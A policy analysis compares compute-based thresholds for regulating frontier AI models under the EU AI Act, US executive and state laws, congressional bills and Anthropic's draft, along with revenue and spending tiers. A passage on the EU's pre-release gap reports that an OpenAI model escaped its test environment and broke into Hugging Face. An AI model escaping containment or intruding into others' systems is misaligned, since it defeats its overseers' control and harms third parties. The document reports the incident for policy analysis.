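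Companies can refuse to sign the Code, but they must then show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

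The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the incident exposed a structural gap, because it is open to interpretation whether the Act's duties cover a model that a company is testing but hasn't released.

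There are also arguments that the testing duty applies before release. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, the Commission dates the model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before that run. The Commission also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. But these interpretations come mostly from guidelines that don't bind the courts, and they are strongest when the company intends to release the model. A company that kept a model purely for its own research could fairly argue that it doesn't have to run any of these tests.

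### Open-source models

The AI Act exempts providers from some duties if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on usage. They need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare it for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they lose all of these exemptions once the model is in the systemic-risk class. They must then meet the same notification, evaluation, incident reporting and security requirements as other providers of models in that class.

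The Commission justifies the exemptions on the grounds that openness brings transparency. That doesn't justify waiving the duties on risk, because publishing a model's weights doesn't show whether it can help with a cyberattack. These duties are arguably harder to meet for an open model, since the provider must keep assessing and reducing risks across the model's lifecycle but can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

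A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the model's provider by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the provider. That company could then have to test a model it did not train and whose training compute it may not know.

### Where the number came from

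The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no separate regime for general-purpose models. Negotiators from the Parliament and the member states added one before reaching a compromise in December 2023. The Commission then said publicly that the 10^25 threshold covered the most advanced models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold seems to have been set just below those two models, rather than at a level where anyone had measured a jump in danger.

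Algolia's *Article 52a*, a copy of the text from before the final renumbering, already has the capability test, the presumption at 10^25 operations and the Commission's power to amend the figure. Legislators explained their choice of measure in the preamble, in a passage reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 111*. They called the figure an "initial threshold" and wanted officials to adjust it as algorithms and hardware improved and to supplement it with benchmarks, but they did not explain why they chose 10^25 instead of, say, 3 × 10^25.

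The Commission has been more open about how it chose 10^23, its indicative threshold for general-purpose models. It based that figure on the compute typically used to train models with a billion parameters, and it published worked examples. The Joint Research Centre's study by Erben and colleagues came out in 2025, after 10^25 became law. The study can therefore help developers apply the 10^25 threshold, but it isn't evidence of why legislators chose it.

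Several flagship systems had already exceeded 10^25 operations by February 2025, according to Epoch AI figures cited in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025). The article also warned that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining compute thresholds. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

Legislators left the 10^25 threshold and the rest of Articles 51 and 52 unchanged when they amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the package's changes more cosmetic than real and thinks it mainly gave Brussels more time, though her criticism concerns the rules for high-risk AI systems, not the threshold.

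### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines, demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrective measures. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, including some above 10^25 operations, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received requests, but the Commission did not publish the full list. That list would have been the closest thing to an official record of which providers the Commission thinks the rules cover.

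In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff to do this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff, and by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

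Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access to labs isn't enough. Providers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that they made these choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This matters for Article 55 because a provider can run every test it promised and still have stopped testing too early.

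### A weak model above the line

Suppose that in December 2026 a mid-sized European company trains a chatbot model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and that the model scores well below the leading models on every general benchmark. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If that figure is about right, the company used a fiftieth of the leaders' compute.

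The presumption covers this model, so the company must notify the Commission. The company should have a good rebuttal, because the legal test compares the model with the most advanced ones and its compute is only twice the threshold. Until the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the company must meet every duty in Article 55. If the decision takes longer than the evaluations, the company will already have done most of the testing required before release, but a successful rebuttal will still end the continuing duties.

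Article 52 lets a provider show that a model above the threshold "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. That wording made sense when the threshold was just below the two best models in the world, but it fits poorly now. CSIS counted around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May 2026, which suggests that the exception may now apply to a large share of the models covered. The Commission would have to examine them one at a time, and it has published no score or ranking below which a model is clearly exempt.

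### A strong model below the line

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and it matches the leading models. *Beyond Training* (2026), following earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways a developer might manage this: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or giving it far more computation when it answers questions. The last is the simplest way to stay under the threshold, because that computation does not count towards 10^25, whereas the compute used to train reused weights does.

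As worded, Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which is all the first condition requires. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider must comply as soon as its model meets the condition, so the company should evaluate the model even if nobody has told it to.

But the Commission also says that, until it adopts further benchmarks or thresholds, only crossing 10^25 operations or heavily modifying a model already in the class triggers the duty to notify. The company has done neither, so it could be subject to the full testing duties without having to notify anyone. This fits poorly with Article 52, which bases the duty to notify on the capabilities themselves.

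The company also has little reason to volunteer. "Most advanced" has no agreed cut-off, so a developer whose model scores a point or two behind the leaders on some benchmarks can tell itself that the model doesn't match them. The Commission can designate the model if it finds out, but without the presumption it has to establish that the model is as capable as the leaders.

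## The 10^26 line in US law

Since 2023, US officials and legislators have copied one figure, 10^26 operations, from text to text in almost identical words, while the duties attached to it have changed much more. They have nearly always used the figure as a definition. American laws don't let a developer above the line argue that its model is too weak to regulate, and they don't extend the rules to models below it. In Europe, both are possible for models near the 10^25 line.

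### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined such a model mainly by its abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. Nobody can apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order also told Commerce to write technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

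A company above that line, or planning to cross it, had to tell Commerce about its training activities, its security measures and who held the model's weights. It also had to report the results of red-team (adversarial) tests. NIST, the federal standards agency, was supposed to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on certain dangers, including biological weapons, the exploitation of software flaws and models that copy themselves.

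The order's wording is closer to a reporting mandate, though people often describe it as a testing mandate. It prescribed no particular test, so a developer that tested less had less to report. It also set no pass mark and gave Commerce no power to stop a release.

The order set a much lower line, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the letters of DNA or the amino acids of proteins. These models are usually far smaller than chatbots, so they would have fallen below the general line, and the ability to design proteins could obviously be misused. The order contains no explanation for the size of the gap, a factor of a thousand.

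The biological line soon applied to ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024. It took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the limit. No model on the market had crossed the general line of 10^26 when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the first public model it puts clearly above 10^26 is xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The general line therefore led to reports about plans and unreleased models, and it probably never covered a chatbot that the public could use.

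Later American laws and bills dropped the separate threshold for biological models. SB 53 and the House bills apply only to foundation models, so a model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside them. This gap is odd because help with biological weapons is one of the main harms these measures are meant to prevent.

### Where the figure came from

The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26 either. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper, had used the figure in July 2023 as an example of a simple cut-off. It was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, so it covered no model then on the market and would have applied only to the next generation.

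Less than six weeks later, EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25, just below the compute used to train the best existing models. Neither the US nor the EU had published an estimate of how much compute makes a model dangerous, so the tenfold gap between their thresholds is better explained by a choice about whether the rules should start with current or future models than by different estimates of the danger.

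For a temporary reporting rule, a round number slightly above the state of the art is defensible. If it is wrong, the government receives a few reports too many or too few, and officials can change it. Commerce proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 that kept 10^26 and asked for quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order. The lack of evidence for the number is more of a problem in a statute, which is harder to amend and can impose heavier duties. The states mostly adopted 10^26 without a new justification, though it had the advantage that developers already knew the figure and had some practice working out whether they would cross it.

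### SB 1047 and the duty to test before release

California's SB 1047 combined the order's compute line with the $100 million cost condition and attached far stricter duties to it.

Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, including its testing procedures, and make sure that it could shut the model down. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not have released the model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from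 2026 it would have needed an independent audit every year.

Early drafts of SB 1047 included a "limited duty exemption" similar to the EU's rebuttal. It exempted a developer from most of the duties if the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model would have hazardous capabilities. Legislators removed the exemption during 2024, before the bill reached Governor Newsom, so the version he vetoed that September gave developers above the compute and cost thresholds no way to argue that it should not cover their models.

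### SB 53 and a definition without exceptions

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. In Counsel Stack's copy of the text, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a model above that threshold, so the law can apply to it months before it has anything to release.

SB 53 also defines the catastrophic risks that a company must assess. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,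 or by evading its developer's or user's control. SB 53 does not require developers to test whether a model discriminates against job applicants, though such discrimination may break other laws.

Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, have duties related to testing. They must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, check whether a model has reached one, and use the results in decisions on release and extensive internal use. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise the assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

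In practice, then, California uses 10^26 to decide which companies must have capability thresholds, and lets those companies decide what the thresholds are.

Suppose a large company uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that turns out to be mediocre. In the EU, the company could try to rebut the presumption. In California, the model counts as a frontier model however badly it performs, and no official can exempt it. But the lack of a right to rebut matters much less there because the duty is light. The company's assessment can honestly conclude that the model is too weak to pose a catastrophic risk, and the published summary can be short.

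The lack of any exception matters more for models below the line. If another company matches the leading models with 9 × 10^25 operations, California has no power like the European Commission's to designate the model. The company need not publish anything about its tests, whatever its revenue, unless it has trained another model with more than 10^26 operations.

### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act was much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It required large developers to keep test records that third parties could use to replicate the tests, and it prohibited them from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendments replaced these rules with California's approach, including its definition of a frontier model.

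From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer in New York must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and summaries of its assessments, but the state will not specify which tests to run. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois's SB 315 is broadly similar to the California law and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audit requirement restores part of what California's legislature deleted from SB 53. It also makes where the line sits matter more, since hiring an auditor costs more than publishing a summary. CSIS finds the same core elements in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

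### South Korea's use of 10^26

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, combines the American threshold with other criteria. Its enforcement decree covers systems trained with at least 10^26 operations only if they also use the most advanced AI technology and their risks could have broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its lifecycle, set up a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, and report to the science ministry on what it has done. The decree does not prescribe specific capability tests, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

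South Korea uses compute as a first filter. As in the EU, a weak model above the line can fall outside the rules, but in South Korea the extra conditions are part of the definition, so the developer has no presumption to overturn. As in California, a strong model just below 10^26 is not covered. When the law took effect, officials said that no existing system, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Epoch AI had already estimated that a few models were above 10^26, so either the extra conditions excluded them or the officials were using different compute figures.

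LawAI, a think tank that works on AI law, recommended something similar in its comments on a draft of the California Report. It called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and suggested combining them with capability evaluations, exemptions or tiers of duties. It said a good definition should track risk, resist circumvention, and be clear and flexible. Of these criteria, the fixed American definition best meets the one for clarity.

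### Bills in Congress

Federal legislators have also relied on 10^26, but they disagree about who should do the testing.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a Department of Energy programme to evaluate AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information such as code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a score that a model must reach before release.

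Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, prefer private assessors licensed by the government. Their June 2026 discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would create "independent verification organizations" to audit whether developers comply with the law and to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong that covers all 269 pages, calls it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far.

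The next month Obernolte introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The compute line stayed at 10^26, but the bill separates two checks that the draft had combined:

- **Compliance audit.** Every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it follows its own published framework.
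- **Adequacy assessment.** A licensed organisation examines whether the framework, the monitoring and the safety measures are good enough. Only "very large" developers, with far higher revenue and spending, face this check.

Under the bill's adequacy assessment, safety measures are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This is demanding for an assessor, who must judge the model's value to society as well as its dangers. Assessors have a reason to put problems in writing, because they can lose their licence if models they verified turn out to fall short, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

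Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would have a regulator set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. An Under Secretary of Commerce would write the requirements within 180 days. They would have to address how a developer tests each model for dangerous capabilities and how it uses the results to make decisions about release and internal use.

The bill's definition of a substantial modification could cause problems for models near the line. Like the state laws, the bill counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it adds any "other substantial modification". But elsewhere it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights, which takes no training compute. A developer that merged several models could argue that the merger changed the model and not its deployment,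 so the compute behind it doesn't count. SB 53 refers to "material modifications" without defining the term, which is vaguer but harder to exploit.

The bill also lets the regulator raise the 10^26 line but not lower it. Its sponsors apparently expect that the main error over time will be covering too many harmless models.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed a lower line of 10^25 operations. That figure appears in a policy framework Anthropic (2026) published in June and, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), in the company's draft bill. Anthropic circulated the draft to a small number of congressional offices, and Politico published the text on October 16, 2026.

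| Proposal | Compute line | Who would check the models or the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 | Department of Energy | Introduced September 2025, not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 | Licensed private organisations | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Independent auditors, plus licensed organisations for the largest developers | Introduced July 2026, not enacted |
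| Anthropic's draft | More than 10^25 | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | Circulated and leaked, with changes promised |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### The dispute over 10^25

Most of the criticism of Anthropic's draft was about provisions other than the compute line. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the draft has no licensing or standards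 for evaluators, who could certify themselves. So a lower line would bring more models under the law, but each would get a weaker outside check than the FRONTIER Act requires for the largest developers.

Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to what he saw as the four main criticisms. He conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate "thresholds", but he meant the harm thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, which Anthropic had taken from California law. Nothing in his remarks on preemption, blocking or the size of the harm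 suggests that Anthropic plans to move the compute line.

David Sacks attacked the compute line the day after the leak, asking whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicting that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He raised the subject again on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argues in part that compliance has fixed costs, which a well-funded laboratory can absorb more easily than a small rival, so a law that covers both helps the laboratory.

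A rough calculation supports the premise that smaller companies can reach 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 35% of its peak speed takes about 8 million hours to perform that many. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run costs about $16 million. A run of 10^26 costs $160 million, and one of 10^27, which Sacks associates with the leading models, costs $1.6 billion. Many start-ups can raise $16 million, and the price will fall as chips improve.

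But Anthropic's June framework covers a developer above the compute threshold only if the company also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Cimino said the leaked draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, so it probably contains a similar test. If it does, neither an independent developer nor a start-up that spends $16 million on a training run and earns $30 million a year would have any duties.

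Sacks's objection is more convincing for companies in the middle. A firm might earn $600 million a year from an AI coding tool and train its own model for it with 2 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not cover the firm, but Anthropic's framework would require it to test the model for risks in biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, publish a risk report every six months and bring in an independent evaluator. The firm could afford this, but the money might be wasted if the model is nowhere near dangerous.

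Anthropic's case for the lower line rests on that last condition. The company says it based its thresholds on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", and it expects that the compute needed to train one may fall over time. If that is right, a fixed line of 10^26 will miss a growing number of dangerous models every year, and the FRONTIER Act's regulator could not correct this, because it could only raise the number. Another argument for 10^25, which Anthropic does not make in the framework's passage on scope, is practical. Companies that sell models above 10^25 in Europe must already evaluate them there unless they rebut the presumption, so an American rule at the same level would duplicate some of the work they already do.

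Neither side has shown how much compute makes a model dangerous. Sacks's comparison with 10^27 shows that a model just above 10^25 used about a hundredth of the leaders' compute, but a model well behind the best can still help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic gives no test results to support its number in the framework's passage on scope. The most useful evidence would be dangerous-capability tests on models between 10^25 and 10^26. If most of them are harmless, Sacks is right about the cost. If several are dangerous, the 10^26 line already misses models that a testing law should cover.

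LawAI's advice on tiers suggests a compromise, with a light duty above 10^25, perhaps to run a few standard tests and publish the results, and audits only above 10^26. Lawmakers could instead set the line at 10^25 and give developers a right of rebuttal like the EU's, though this would help small developers little unless the regulator had a deadline to answer.

Hashim reports that both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed either bill in that form, its threshold would replace the states' thresholds. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would then be covered nationwide under Anthropic's draft, if its developer was large enough, but nowhere under the FRONTIER Act.

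## Revenue and spending tests on the developer

A compute threshold treats a start-up and a technology giant alike if they train models of the same size. To spare the start-up, American legislators have added conditions about money. People often confuse three of them:

- **Training cost** is the price of the computation used for one model, usually at market rates for renting chips.
- **Annual revenue** is what a company takes in over a year from everything it sells, before it pays any costs.
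- **Total AI spending** is what a company pays to develop AI over some period, including salaries, failed experiments and models it never releases.

A company might train a model with $160 million of computation, take in $300 million a year in revenue and spend $1.5 billion a year on AI research. It would exceed SB 1047's $100 million threshold for training cost and the $1 billion spending threshold in Anthropic's proposed federal framework, but fall below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

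### SB 53's $500 million test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

The statute does not limit gross revenues to AI products or to sales in California, so a company can count as large even if its revenue comes from groceries or it is losing money. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under the same control, whether directly or through intermediaries. The test uses gross revenues from the last full calendar year. A laboratory that takes in $200 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 therefore stays in the lighter category until January 1, 2028, even if it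 releases its most capable model in mid-2027. The heavier duties apply from that date because the statute has no grace period.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish the short transparency report when it releases a model. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a serious danger.

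The duties that involve testing, including the safety framework and the summaries of risk assessments, apply only to developers above $500 million. A large frontier developer must also give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and update them every month on what it has done in response.

The revenue threshold also determines who can be fined, because the civil penalty of up to $1 million applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that ignores the transparency report requirement breaks the law but faces no penalty under it, though the Attorney General might try a more general statute, such as California's unfair competition law. Employees can still sue a smaller developer that retaliates against them.

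The bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025 had only a compute threshold. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million a year "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the figure was $500 million, an increase the committee lists among several changes that narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. Neither figure came with an estimate of what compliance would cost a company of that size.

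### The training-cost tests that legislators dropped

SB 1047 had tried to protect small companies with a test based on training cost. At first the bill covered any model trained with 10^26 operations or expected to perform about as well as such a model would have in 2024. After the Senate passed the bill in May 2024, legislators in the Assembly narrowed it to models that met both of two conditions: training used more than 10^26 operations, and the computation cost more than $100 million. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* argued that this change damaged the bill most, because a strong model trained cheaply would no longer be covered.

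The law firm Orrick (2024) explains how the cost was calculated. The developer reasonably assessed the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training and applied it to the operations used. The amount the developer actually paid did not matter, so a company with its own data centre could not get below the threshold by pointing to cheap electricity.

The cost condition addressed a common criticism of the bill, that ordinary companies would soon be able to afford 10^26 operations as computing became cheaper. With Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, such a run costs about $160 million, so the compute threshold decides which models the bill covers. Below $1.25 an hour, the same run costs less than $100 million, and the cost threshold decides instead. At 50 cents an hour, $100 million buys 2.5 × 10^26 operations, and every model trained with fewer is exempt. From $1.25 down, the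 fixed dollar figure would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold each time chips improved.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that a state agency could have updated the compute thresholds after 2027 but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. Companies could therefore have relied on the $100 million minimum, but only the legislature could have lowered it if a cheaper model turned out to be dangerous.

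Training cost is also easy to understate. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers can keep much of their work away from oversight by counting only the final training run and leaving out repeated computation and abandoned branches. A developer that spent $90 million on the final run and $60 million on discarded branches could report either $90 million or $150 million, depending on the accounting rule.

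New York's original RAISE Act applied a training-cost test to both the model and the company. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the company must have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Because this total could only grow, a company that passed the threshold could not fall back below it after a bad year. A company with no sales could also meet the test.

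New York dropped its cost tests to match California. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders agreed on the revenue test when she signed the bill in December 2025, although the text she signed still contained the old thresholds. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, Morrison Foerster expects the shared definition to make it easier to comply in both states and says the definition narrows the group of companies with the heavier duties. Unlike SB 53, the amended law exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

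Using the same test in California and New York saves companies work, but that would be equally true if both states used New York's. Revenue has a practical advantage over training cost because accountants already calculate it every year for other purposes. But it measures what a company has sold, which may have little to do with what it has built.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July 2026, combines revenue with total AI spending. According to the bill's text, both cover the preceding 36 months, include affiliates, and are recalculated on the first day of every month. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

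| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI-related spending over 36 months | Duties that start at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report for each new model, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration and fees, regular reports on risks from internal use |
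| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

A company must meet both the revenue and spending conditions to enter a higher tier. The large tier begins at about $17 million of revenue and $333 million of AI spending a year, averaged over three years. The revenue condition is therefore far easier to meet than California's, and for most companies the spending condition will determine their tier.

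A company's spending counts if it goes to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". Because security and evaluation are included, spending more on safety moves a company closer to the heavier duties, though these costs are probably a small part of the total. The cost of running a finished model for customers is not included. A company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers would have to divide the cost of the chips between the two uses, and the definition gives no method for doing so.

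Accounting choices matter less, because the bill counts what a company has paid or incurred even if its books spread the amount over several years, as they normally do for a data centre. The bill also counts spending on any kind of AI, so a carmaker that trained one frontier model would have to include what it spent on self-driving software.

Small developers in the lowest tier would face stronger enforcement than in California. Every frontier developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend any frontier developer's model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But only very large developers would have an independent assessor, which must refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. For small developers, the Secretary would depend on incident reports, whistleblowers or the government's own information.

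The regulator could raise the revenue and spending thresholds, as it could the compute threshold, but could not lower them. It would have to review them at least every two years, taking into account inflation and the cost of training.

Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that he wants the bill to reach only the handful of companies with substantial investments in AI research, so that smaller ones can spend their time on new technology. This reason supports the spending condition but not the revenue condition. The bill puts a company that invests billions and sells nothing in the lowest tier, despite its substantial investment. Anthropic's framework avoids this by covering companies that meet either its revenue condition or its spending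 condition.

### The argument for regulating the company

All these laws and bills first require a model above the compute threshold, then add a test of the company's revenue or spending. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose dropping the model requirement. As an example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Dean Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is at Yale University.

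They accept that the law has to use proxies, and object only that training compute is becoming a poor one. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train but beat many much larger models at mathematics and programming. Models like this improve a lot when they use more computation to work on an answer, and training thresholds don't count that computation.

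They also think training compute will become harder to define. If a model keeps learning after its release, legislators would have to decide whether running it for customers counts as training. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, legislators would have to decide whether a small model with that design is covered too. States could reach different answers, and companies would have a reason to prefer whichever kept them below the threshold.

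They also know of no better property of models to use. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, and if legal duties began only when a company found one, companies would have a reason not to look for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the risk does not come from any particular model. A company might let a rival government steal the design of a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together on one task, or combine a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons with a weaker model that does. Rules about individual models would miss these dangers. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing whole companies for much the same reason, but their support is only partly independent because Ball and Ramakrishnan are among their many co-authors.

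The rest of the argument is that a spending line is easier to administer. The set of leading companies changes more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to update the line less often and could follow the changes more easily. A high line also spares start-ups and lets a regulator with few technical staff concentrate on the five to ten American firms that matter most. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators instead approve products one at a time, because a pill seldom becomes more dangerous through anything the company does after it leaves the factory.

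The premise about risks outside the model is the most convincing, but it concerns what the duties should contain. It does not show that coverage should depend on the company's spending. SB 53 already uses a compute trigger and requires large developers to describe their security, internal governance and internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a combination would bring many of the benefits they want, and call it a sensible intermediate step.

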